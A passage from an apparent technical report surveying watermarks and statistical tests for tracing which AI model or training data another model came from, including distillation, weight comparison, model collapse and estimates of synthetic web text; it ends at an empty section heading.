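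The method has several practical limits. If the suspect model uses a different tokenizer, the tester can score only tokens that both vocabularies contain. Rewording can also damage a question. For example, the eight-billion-parameter model garbled a physics problem that a larger model reworded correctly. A cheater can also reword the questions again, or train the model to produce only the answers, so that it never learns to predict the marked wording.

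Owners of other text can mark it the same way before publishing if they accept a reworded version. Rewording long documents in sections shortens them less and makes the mark easier to detect. When Fernandez and colleagues reworded 4,000-token excerpts from Dickens whole, the model shortened them by 30% and the mark had a p-value of about 10^-25. When they used 500-token sections, with earlier sections supplied as context, the text shrank by 14% and the p-value was about 10^-198. The method works much less well on code. In the setting that gave the strongest marks for an eight-billion-parameter model, only 71% of the reworded programs still worked, and the detector found the mark in 29% of those, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Any trace in a model trained on such code would therefore be harder to find.

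### A trace in the student and a mark in its answers

All the tests so far pool thousands of predictions or more to reach a conclusion about a model. They do not show that anyone could detect the teacher's mark in a single answer from the student. Someone filtering a future training set has only the answers and usually does not know which model wrote them.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the mark reaches the student model's writing. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 marked answers from GLM-4, prompted it with unrelated web text, and ran the ordinary detector on its output, a million tokens at a time.

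| Tokens in the window | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p below 10^-25,000 | p below 10^-4,000 |
| 1 | p below 10^-2,500 | p below 10^-880 |
| 2 | p = 2 × 10^-23 | p = 0.58 |
| 3 | p = 0.14 | p = 0.64 |

With no window, the student in effect inherited a readable watermark, and 1,000 tokens of its green-list output gave a p-value of 10^-28. With a two-token window, 100,000 tokens gave a p-value of only 0.002, and with a three-token window, even a million tokens were not enough to detect the watermark. The distillation test, however, detected SynthID-Text with a three-token window in the Qwen student, with a p-value of about 10^-14. The two experiments used different models and data, but their results probably differ mainly because the distillation test used the student's weights and the same text it had trained on. A student can therefore hold a trace of a watermark that its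 provider's detector will never find in the student's published answers.

Some researchers want the student to inherit a readable mark. If an open-weight model had learned the mark into its parameters, people who downloaded it could no longer remove the mark by changing the sampling software. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) sets a strict standard, that the student must produce text the detector flags about as often as the teacher's, without special sampling software. One of its methods trains the student on marked text, as ordinary distillation does. The other trains the student to match the teacher's altered probabilities for every possible next token, and can use ordinary human writing. This gives the student much more information at each position, but it requires the teacher's probabilities, so only a cooperating developer can use it. According to *OpenStamp*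 (2026), which proposes a way to mark open models without training, distilling a watermark works but takes a lot of computing power and data.

If a student model inherits its teacher's mark strongly enough for a detector to read it, the detector would wrongly attribute the student's answers to the teacher.

### Paraphrasing, mixed teachers and removal

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can remove the trace of the mark while keeping what the student learns. They first had DIPPER, the older paraphrasing model, reword all the training answers. With a green list and a one-token window, the p-value for 30,000 tokens of the student's output rose from 10^-78 to 10^-7. With SynthID-Text and the same window, it rose from 10^-28 to 0.015. With a green list and a two-token window, no trace was detectable even in a million tokens. Rewriting web pages to improve a dataset could also weaken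 or remove the trace by accident.

Paraphrasing lowered the student models' scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, by 15% to 32%. I doubt this would deter anyone now, because current models paraphrase far better than DIPPER.

More targeted paraphrasing, which avoids the wording the watermark appears to favor, removed the trace from the student's output in every setting. So did a correction applied after training, which counteracts the inherited preferences as the student generates text. The correction lowered scores by less than 5% on any benchmark and sometimes raised them. However, it changes only the student's output, so the trace would presumably remain in the weights, and a tester who obtained them could run the test without the correction. Pan and colleagues looked for the mark only in generated text, so their results show that removal works against a tester who has no access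 to the weights, but not that it would defeat the more sensitive test.

Using several teachers also weakens each trace. When half of the training answers came from a teacher with a green list and half from one with SynthID-Text, the green-list p-value rose from 10^-28 to 10^-8 and the SynthID-Text p-value from 10^-10 to 0.003. When two green-list keys were exact opposites, their preferences cancelled out and neither detector found anything. Real keys would not be opposites, but detection still became steadily harder as the team added teachers with random keys and kept the total amount of data fixed. The student performed as well as before. A web crawl also mixes text from several providers and generations of keys.

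### Image generators

Ning Yu and colleagues reported in 2021 that hidden messages in training photographs could pass into generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. In a GAN, one network makes pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from the training pictures, so the first learns to reproduce whatever the training pictures have in common, including a hidden message. The ordinary decoder could then read the message in individual generated pictures.

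Watermarks have passed less readily into diffusion models. Meintz and colleagues found that existing watermarks for diffusion models did not carry over to a new diffusion model trained on the marked pictures. Encoding the pictures as latents erased some of the marks. Others survived encoding but disappeared during training, when noise is repeatedly added to the latents and the model learns to remove it.

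Generators that build a picture from a sequence of tokens behave more like language models, and watermarks in their choice of tokens can pass to a model trained on their pictures in a similar way. Meintz and colleagues designed WIAR to pass on like this. *BitMark* (2025) describes a watermark for generators that produce each picture as a long series of bits. The watermark favours certain patterns among those bits. After a second model of the same architecture was fine-tuned on marked pictures, the detector found the mark in 99.7% of that model's own pictures, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

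This result is much stronger than any for text with a window of two or more tokens, because it applies to single pictures. But the conditions were favourable, since the second model had the same architecture as the first and was fine-tuned instead of trained from scratch. A generator with a different encoder would represent the same pictures with different bits, and the pattern might not survive. So developers can't assume that the SynthID mark in the flooded-street picture would pass into a model trained on it. They would have to test that watermark with the encoder and type of generator they plan to use.

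## Establishing which model another was built from

Suppose a company says it built its chatbot from scratch, and a rival suspects otherwise. The company may have fine-tuned an open-weight model, merged several by averaging their weights, or quantized one by storing its weights with less precision to save memory. It may also have distilled the rival's model by training on outputs from its API, without ever having the rival's weights. The tests the rival can run depend on what access it has to the company's model.

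| What the tester can get | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| The suspect model's weights | Compare them with the supposed ancestor's weights, and run every test below |
| Its probabilities for text the tester chooses | Check whether it remembers the order of the ancestor's training data |
| Its answers to prompts the tester chooses | Try secret trigger phrases, or run a rougher version of the training-order test |
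| Only text that it wrote | Look for a watermark that the ancestor's weights produce |

### Marks planted in the weights

Because sampling software adds the big providers' text watermarks, an open-weight developer has to change the weights themselves, so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Choose one layer of the model. For each weight in it, draw a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with a small standard deviation, σ. These numbers are the key.
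2. Add the key to the weights and use the changed model.
3. To test a text, work out how the original model's log-probability for that text would change if each weight in the layer rose slightly. This list of slopes is called the gradient.
4. Multiply each slope by the key number for the same weight and add up the results. Divide the total by σ times the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared slopes).

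If the marked model wrote the text, moving the weights towards the key should make the text more likely, so the score tends to be positive. Under the null hypothesis, the text and the key are independent. The score then follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) whoever wrote the text, because a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed.

In a toy example, a layer has three weights, a σ of 0.02 and a key of 0.02, -0.01 and 0.03. If the slopes for some text are 2, -1 and 2, multiplying each by its key value and adding the results gives 0.11. The gradient's length is 3, so the score is 0.11 / (0.02 × 3), or 1.83, and the p-value is about 0.03. A real layer has millions of weights, but the calculation is the same. A tester with many texts from one suspect can add the texts' gradients together and run the test once, which keeps the p-value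 exact.

*OpenStamp* adds a watermark by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. The change combines three steps in one table of numbers. The first step transforms the internal state so that passages with similar meanings have similar values. The second uses those values to approximate a choice from a fixed set of token lists, called green lists. The third raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as the original, so it tends to lead to the same list. After another model paraphrased 200-token passages, the detector still found the watermark in 91% of those from a Llama model and 79% of those from a Mistral model, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

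OpenStamp's detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. It finds more marks than GaussMark, but it gives no p-value that holds for every text, because typical scores on unmarked text vary with who wrote it. The developer also has to keep the original weights secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

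### How planted marks survive changes to the model

Stable Signature trains an image generator's decoder to hide a message in every picture it produces. But in 2024 researchers showed that fine-tuning the decoder on ordinary pictures removes the message while leaving the images looking much the same.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in language models. The researchers put several marks into Llama 2 7B, changed the model in ways common on model-sharing sites, and tested 100 passages of 200 tokens after each change. The table shows detection at a false-positive rate of 5%. The bias mark, from *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues), adds a fixed random amount to each token's score.

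| Change to the model | Green list trained into the weights | GaussMark | Bias mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantized to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Half of the weights set to zero (WANDA) | 100% | 97% | Not tested |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| Merged, with 70% of the weight on the original | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| Small add-on layers trained on web text, 500 steps | 76% | 86% | 94% |
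| All weights fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% | 24% |
| All weights fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% | 51% |

With 100 passages per test, the mid-range figures could be off by about ten points, but the pattern is clear. Quantization and pruning (setting weights to zero) are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so they preserve the mark too. Merging the model with the unmarked original dilutes the mark. Fine-tuning on general web text damages it more than fine-tuning on mathematics, probably because web text retrains the model on ordinary word frequencies, which the mark had distorted.

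Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the bias mark cannot be removed without ruining the model. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the original model and that, after seeing the marked one, the attacker's guesses about the original are centred on the marked version. Removing the mark then ruins the model because it takes a much larger change to the weights than adding the mark did. In their experiments, the strongest attack had to reduce text quality to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

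But the assumption fails when someone fine-tunes on web text, because that text is an independent source of information about good writing. In Gloaguen and colleagues' test, 500 steps of fine-tuning cut detection to 24%, and the model's text became slightly more predictable, not worse. Most popular open models also lack the component that holds this mark, so the developer has to add one, which a user can then delete.

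A tester who has the suspect model's weights has a much better chance of finding the mark, even when it can no longer be detected in the model's text. Christ and colleagues' second detector subtracts the original biases from the suspect's and checks whether the difference lines up with the key. If fine-tuning changed 50,000 biases by ten times as much as the mark did, in directions unrelated to the key, I calculate that the match would still be about 22 standard deviations above chance.

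Newer marks last longer in some conditions. OpenStamp fine-tuned marked Llama models to follow instructions and still detected the mark in all the news-style passages, but in only 70% of answers to instructions, at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the trained-in green list, the figures were 95% and 9%. A tester should therefore collect text on subjects far from the suspect model's speciality. For example, a medical chatbot's remarks about football may be better evidence of its origin than its medical advice.

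An attacker could also replace OpenStamp's marked layer and retrain it, but this takes a lot of training. After retraining on 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before the replacement.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested OpenStamp more severely, with 64-token passages and a fixed threshold.

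| Change to the model | Detected, Llama 2 7B | Detected, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Quantized to 8 bits | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| 30% of the weights set to zero | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Small add-on layers trained on web text, 500 steps | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The fine-tuning left the marked layer unchanged but altered the layers before it, and their new output weakened the mark. These detection rates overstate the loss, though. The threshold was strict enough to exclude all 500 passages from each unmarked model, and the detector's scores still separated most marked passages from unmarked ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would catch about two thirds of the fine-tuned Llama model's passages and two fifths of the Mistral model's. A tester could then get a clear answer by pooling a few dozen passages.

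Merging is the other common threat. Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, hosts more than 40,000 merged models, according to Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. To help the watermark survive merging, they average the model being marked with the unmarked original at every training step, in random proportions, and adjust the marked model so that the average also produces marked text. With one common merging method, this raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

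It also tested merging models that share a marked ancestor. Fine-tuning a marked model on German or mathematics cut detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. Merging the German and mathematics versions made the mark easier to detect than in either one, presumably because each round of fine-tuning had damaged the mark differently and averaging cancelled some of the damage.

Some marks in the weights also pass to a student model through distillation. Te Lintelo and colleagues put a mark into a few sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model and could still detect it in 60% to 66% of texts after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. When they distilled the model into an ordinary student model without such sub-networks, the detector flagged 79% to 81% of the student's texts. This helps catch copies, but finding the mark doesn't show whether somebody took the weights or only trained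 on the outputs.

te Lintelo and colleagues also show how easily a tester can accuse an innocent relative. When they set their threshold for one model using only that model's unmarked text, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing and 4.5% of text from an unmarked fine-tune of the same base model. When they also used human writing, text from another model family and text from the unmarked fine-tune to set the threshold, the average rates for those three kinds of text were between 0.4% and 1.3%. Any test of lineage should include innocent fine-tunes of this sort, because they are the models most likely to resemble the suspect for legitimate reasons.

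### Secret trigger phrases

A developer can also train a model to give a specific odd answer to an odd prompt, such as a random string of digits in reply to a meaningless phrase. To test a suspected copy, the developer sends it the phrase and checks the reply. The test doesn't require access to the copy's weights or output probabilities, and a few queries may be enough. Suppose the developer planted ten phrases, and an unrelated model would give each expected answer at most once in 1,000 tries. Three correct answers out of ten would happen by chance at most about once in eight million tests.

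A model's trained response to a secret phrase may well survive ordinary fine-tuning, because the phrase never appears in the new training data. In distillation, the student model usually doesn't learn the response, because nobody prompts the teacher with the phrase. In te Lintelo and colleagues' comparison of methods, PathMark, which reacts only to trigger inputs, survives theft of the weights but not distillation. A suspect can also block strange prompts or refuse to answer them. Once a developer reveals a phrase to prove a case, anyone can train the response away, so each phrase can support only about one public accusation.

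### Comparing two sets of weights

The methods described so far work only if the developer planned ahead. Other tests use traces that training leaves by accident, and the strongest of these compares the two models' weights directly.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to different features of the text. Their order is arbitrary, so swapping units 17 and 300, along with their connections, would not change the model's behavior. Because training starts from random weights, nothing makes similar units end up in the same positions in two separately trained models, but a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of the model it was built from.

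Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairing with the best overall match, and check whether the paired units have the same positions. With ten units, all the positions would match by chance once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units. They compute a p-value for each layer and combine these with Fisher's method.

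The null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from independent random starting weights. If the training method treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do, the p-values are exact regardless of what data either developer used. The team checked this by testing two models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and found no sign of a relationship.

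Among 21 models with the Llama 7B design, 69 of the 210 pairs are related. The test identified all 69, often with p-values too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. It worked even for Llemma, a mathematics model built from Code Llama, which Meta had built from Llama 2. The training added since Llama 2 used about 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training.

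The test also confirmed a real case. In early 2024 somebody leaked Miqu-70B, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was an early Mistral model retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues compared its weights with those of Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small to store. The p-value for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same design but a separate origin, was 0.57.

Comparing the models' outputs is much less reliable. Code Llama was built from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and models trained on similar web pages behave alike even if neither was built from the other. I wouldn't put much weight on an accusation based on similar answers or on a chatbot calling itself by another company's name.

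Someone who knows about the test can evade it by shuffling the hidden units after copying a model. Zhu and colleagues designed another version for models whose units respond through two linked sets of weights. It matches the two models' units once with each set and checks whether the matchings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the agreement remains. The scores from this version are not guaranteed to be valid p-values, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be, and the test still identified every related pair. It also works between models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

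The test doesn't detect distillation, which copies no weights, so a distilled student counts as independent of its teacher, however much it learned from it. The test also doesn't show which of two related models came first. Two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2 also test as related, though neither was built from the other, so an investigator needs release dates or a third model to work out the lineage.

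### The order of the training data

Most suspect models are chatbots behind an API, so a tester can't examine their weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a trace that can be measured without them. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the exact order is unique to one training run. If a suspect model tends to assign slightly higher probability to the later examples than to the earlier ones, it probably descends from that run.

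The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the order in which the developer used its training data. The tester needs a record of that order and the suspect's probabilities for a sample of the training texts. The tester then computes the correlation between each text's probability and its position in the order. If the developer shuffled the data, the false-positive rate is exactly what the tester sets, even if the suspect trained on all the same documents in another order.

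The correlations are only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error above zero with 10,000 examples and ten standard errors above zero with a million. Some texts are easier for any model to predict, which adds noise. Comparing the suspect model's probabilities with those of an unrelated model removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

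The team tested 41 models that other people had built from Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and five million for each OLMo model. In all but six cases, the p-value was 10^-8 or lower. The three highest p-values, all above 10^-5, came from Pythia models that had also become far worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works, with more noise, when an API returns only text and the tester has to estimate the probabilities from it.

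When the tester has only text that the suspect has already written, the evidence is much weaker. One version of the test counts short phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data and checks whether the parts used later in training share more. Kuditipudi and colleagues say this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest it takes more. For an unmodified model, the typical p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, 0.025 with 1.3 million and 0.002 with 6.4 million. The test might be enough to estimate how much of a website a model wrote, but not to identify the author of a blog.

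Another version needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of the original model's training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect model's text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was 0.001, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working once fine-tuning had used about 1% as much data as the original training.

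All these versions of the test need the order of the training data, which commercial developers rarely publish. A developer can run the test privately, but outsiders have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test without seeing the rest of the data.

### Signed records of a model's origin

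A developer could also say what it built a model from. On Hugging Face, developers can name the base model on a new model's description page, called a model card, and specify whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy. A bill of materials is a more formal list of the models, datasets and software that went into a product, and the CycloneDX and SPDX standards both have formats for AI. Model signing works much like a C2PA manifest. Software hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes, so anyone can check that a download is exactly what the developer released.

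A valid signature is exact, unlike a statistical test, but it covers only the files it was made for. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hashes, so the signature then shows only that the files are different, not that the new model came from the old one. The new model can be traced this way only if the person who did the fine-tuning records the link, and somebody hiding a model's origin won't. Licences can require disclosure, as Meta's does by making products that use its models display "Built with Meta Llama 3", but this relies on the same people's honesty.

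Records made in good faith can also be wrong, and signing them doesn't catch the error. One Pythia model, which researchers often use to study training, is documented as trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test instead matched the model to the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^-60.

Signed records are still the best evidence of timing. If a developer signs and time-stamps each model at release, an investigator who finds two related sets of weights has evidence of which existed first. The weights alone can't provide that evidence.

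### From a low p-value to a conclusion

Distillation is the hardest case, because the student shares no weights with its teacher and probably no trigger phrases. The main evidence is a radioactivity test, which checks for the teacher's watermark key in the student's predictions. Suppose Anthropic runs this test on another company's open-weight model and gets a p-value of 10^-12, while unrelated models and unused keys give ordinary results, so the test seems sound.

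Anthropic can now conclude that text marked with its key influenced the model, but not that the company queried Claude. The text may have come from a web crawl, or from a dataset that a contractor or stranger made with Claude. The p-value is also not evidence of intent, since engineers who collect a trillion tokens don't know what is in most of them.

The web-crawl explanation becomes more plausible every month. Suppose 10% of developers have distilled Claude directly and the test finds a trace in 90% of their models. A positive result is then stronger evidence of direct distillation when fewer of the other developers' models also carry a trace.

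| Other developers' models with a trace | Chance that a model with a trace was distilled directly |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the test gives Anthropic no information, because the estimate is still the 10% it started with. The p-value could be 10^-12 in every row. It measures the evidence against the model having had no exposure to marked text at all, and once marked text is all over the web, almost every new model will have had some.

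A better test would compare the answers Anthropic sent to the accounts it suspects with a similar set it sent to other customers, both marked with the same key. Web text in the training data should affect the results for both sets about equally, so if the trace is much stronger for the suspected accounts' answers, the company probably trained on those answers in particular. The test requires logs, and it would fail if the account holders had published the answers themselves.

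Giving each customer a separate watermark key would make the link more direct. Phan and colleagues describe watermarks that can identify a user or a session, but warn that they make keys harder to manage and that accepting many keys raises the risk of false detections. Even a perfect match would identify only the account that received the text. Showing who trained a model on it, and whether they knew where it came from, would take contracts, payment records or testimony.

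### Public accusations of distillation

The best-known accusations have relied on account records instead of tests on the models. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled its models, but didn't publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request details and information from other firms.

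Records of queries to a model are good evidence of who asked the questions, which a watermark can't show. They are weaker evidence that a company trained on the answers, because it might have collected them only to compare models. A trace of the answers in the finished model would be evidence of that training, so the two kinds of evidence are much stronger together.

DeepSeek answered the 2025 accusation in material published with its *Nature* paper that September. It said that its R1 model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It also said that the base model's training data came from the web, where some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. OpenAI didn't announce its text watermark until October 2026, so those pages probably carry no mark that could help test this explanation.

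## Finding synthetic data in future training sets

Developers wanted to find machine-written text in training data long before ChatGPT. In 2011, Ashish Venugopal and colleagues at Google designed a watermark for machine translations for this purpose. Translation software was trained on translated pages from the web, and some of those pages were its own earlier output, along with its mistakes. Sander and colleagues still list "preventing self-training on generated data" among the uses of TextSeal.

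A newer worry is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. How much effort a developer should put into finding synthetic text depends partly on how serious that danger is.

### Model collapse

The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained chains of models, each on the previous model's output, using the small language model OPT-125m for text. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the models first lost rare material and eventually produced only a narrow range of outputs.

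Chance alone can cause the early losses. If a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case, no later model in the chain can learn it. Models also add their own errors because they cannot represent their training data perfectly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that this chain is unrealistic, because developers add new data to what they already have. When real and synthetic data accumulated, the models did not collapse.

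A toy calculation shows why, and why the argument continued. The "model" is an estimate of one average, made from a batch of human data. Each generation produces a new batch of the same size, scattered around its own estimate. The table gives the expected squared error after ten generations, with the error from the first human batch set to 1.

| Data used for the tenth estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|
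| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 |
| The human batch and all nine synthetic ones | 1.55 |
| The human batch alone | 1 |
| Ten human batches | 0.1 |

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new error of the same size. If the batches accumulate instead, the nth batch is only 1/n of the data and adds 1/n² of the first batch's squared error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times that first error. After ten batches, the mixture is still about 15 times worse than ten human batches, and slightly worse than the first human batch alone.

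Whether 1.55 counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines collapse as an error that grows without limit, which accumulation prevents. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and the mixture in the table would qualify. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition.

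*Context Collapse* also cites a proof of "strong" collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The error that remains may be very small, though. In the toy model, if 0.1% of the data comes from a source with the wrong average, the estimate will always be off by 0.1% of that source's error, however much data the developer adds. Language models are much more complicated than an average, so the practical effect remains an open question.

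*Position* (2025), a paper on the meanings of "model collapse", analyses a simple model in which the number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the size of each training set. With training sets as large as today's, total collapse would be so distant that it poses "virtually no present threat", although rare material would disappear sooner.

By 2026 there was little dispute that training only on synthetic data leads to collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replaces real data in every generation, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) agrees that purely synthetic training causes collapse, and cites a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough to prevent it. Researchers still disagree about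 how much mixing synthetic and real data reduces quality. A developer with an archive of old crawls already has the main protection against collapse. Many developers also add rewritten web pages on purpose, as Niklaus and colleagues did, so they may want to identify synthetic text without deleting all of it.

### How much web text is synthetic

Several recent studies ran detectors on large samples of web pages, looking for patterns typical of AI writing rather than watermarks. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, but covered all languages. The marketing agency Graphite used the same source for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues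 (2026) sampled the Internet Archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*.

| Study | Pages counted | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
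| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | The same | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% |

The estimates differ largely because the studies counted different things. New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes pages from before ChatGPT. Graphite looked only at articles and lists, and counted only those it judged to be mainly AI-written. A 2025 study by the marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), found at least some AI content in 74% of new pages.

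The gap between Pew's estimate for all English pages (10%) and that of Visokay and colleagues (33%) is harder to explain. Both teams used the same archive and the same main detector, one month apart. Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for errors by running their detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a false alarm. At their settings, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages in those crawls and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Pew's settings were apparently stricter, since Pew flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021. For both estimates to be right, Pew's version would have to catch only about 28% of English pages with AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimated that theirs caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English benchmark texts.

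Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for the synthetic share across all languages, which is probably too narrow. In their model, Binoculars did little better than chance on web pages, so the estimate depends heavily on one other detector and on assumptions about how that detector's errors changed after 2022. Dataset planners should treat the synthetic share of English pages as uncertain by a factor of three.

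Dolezal and colleagues think there is now enough AI text to make model collapse a practical concern for pretraining. They leave open whether collapse happens when the synthetic text comes from many different models, as it does on the web.

### What a watermark filter would find

The share of synthetic items that a watermark filter finds is coverage × survival × true-positive rate. Here, survival is the share of marked items that reach the dataset with a readable mark, and the true-positive rate is the share of those that the detector identifies. Many published survival rates, such as OpenAI's 17% after heavy synonym replacement, already account for the detector's misses, so multiplying them by coverage alone gives the share found.

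In a hypothetical case with round numbers, 60% of synthetic pages carry a mark when generated, 50% of those marks survive, and a detector finds 80% of the surviving marks. Of 1,000 synthetic pages, 600 start with a mark, 300 keep it, and the detector finds 240, or 24% of the total. A perfect detector would raise this to 30%, and perfect survival would raise it to 48%. Even with both, the filter would miss the 40% of pages that never had a mark.

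If 33% of a million English pages are synthetic, this filter would find 79,200 of the 330,000 synthetic pages. After the developer removes the pages the filter finds, 27% of the remaining pages would still be synthetic.

Coverage of 60% is currently far too optimistic for text, because a crawl includes years of older pages. Most AI text from before August 2026 has no watermark, although some of Gemini's does. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of English pages with AI text had been rising by 10.8 percentage points a year. If that continues, about a quarter of the synthetic English pages in a crawl from August 2027 will be less than a year old. If 60% of those had a mark, coverage would be 15% and the filter would find only 6% of the synthetic pages.

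*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duty began. Only 18 marked their images in any machine-readable way, and six used a hidden watermark. Ten of the 11 providers that ran their own models in their own products marked images, but services built on other companies' models often did not. The share of images that were marked was probably higher than these counts suggest, because the largest providers were the most likely to mark them.

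### False alarms and the number of keys

In the earlier example from Phan and colleagues, with one marked document in 1,000, fewer than half of the detector's flags were correct. That is far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone, but it is acceptable for a filter because the developer loses only 0.1% of the unmarked documents. Marks are also far more common in the million English pages above, where 99,000 still have a readable mark. At the same false-positive rate, the filter correctly flags 79,200 pages and wrongly flags about 900.

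Testing for several companies' marks makes false alarms much more common, because each additional key tested can produce one. Six large providers have signed the European Code. If each has five current or retired keys, testing for all their marks means checking every document against 30 keys. If each company's marks are on 0.1% of the documents, at most 0.6% of the documents carry any of these marks.

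| Test on a million documents | Correct flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one key, 0.1% false-positive rate | 900 | 999 |
| Six companies, 30 keys, 0.1% for each key | 5,400 | About 29,400 |
| Six companies, 30 keys, 0.1% for all keys together | About 3,900 | About 990 |

In the last row, each key can wrongly flag only about one document in 30,000. If scores follow a bell curve, this stricter threshold lowers the true-positive rate from 90% to about 65%. Phan and colleagues recommend that developers report the false-positive rate across all the keys they plan to use.

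Providers could get around the problem by all sharing one key. According to Sander and colleagues, TextSeal2 can merge any number of keys, including public ones, without weakening the provider's own test. A dataset builder could then run a single test for the shared key, although that test would be weaker because it uses only one of the merged keys.

### Testing a whole site

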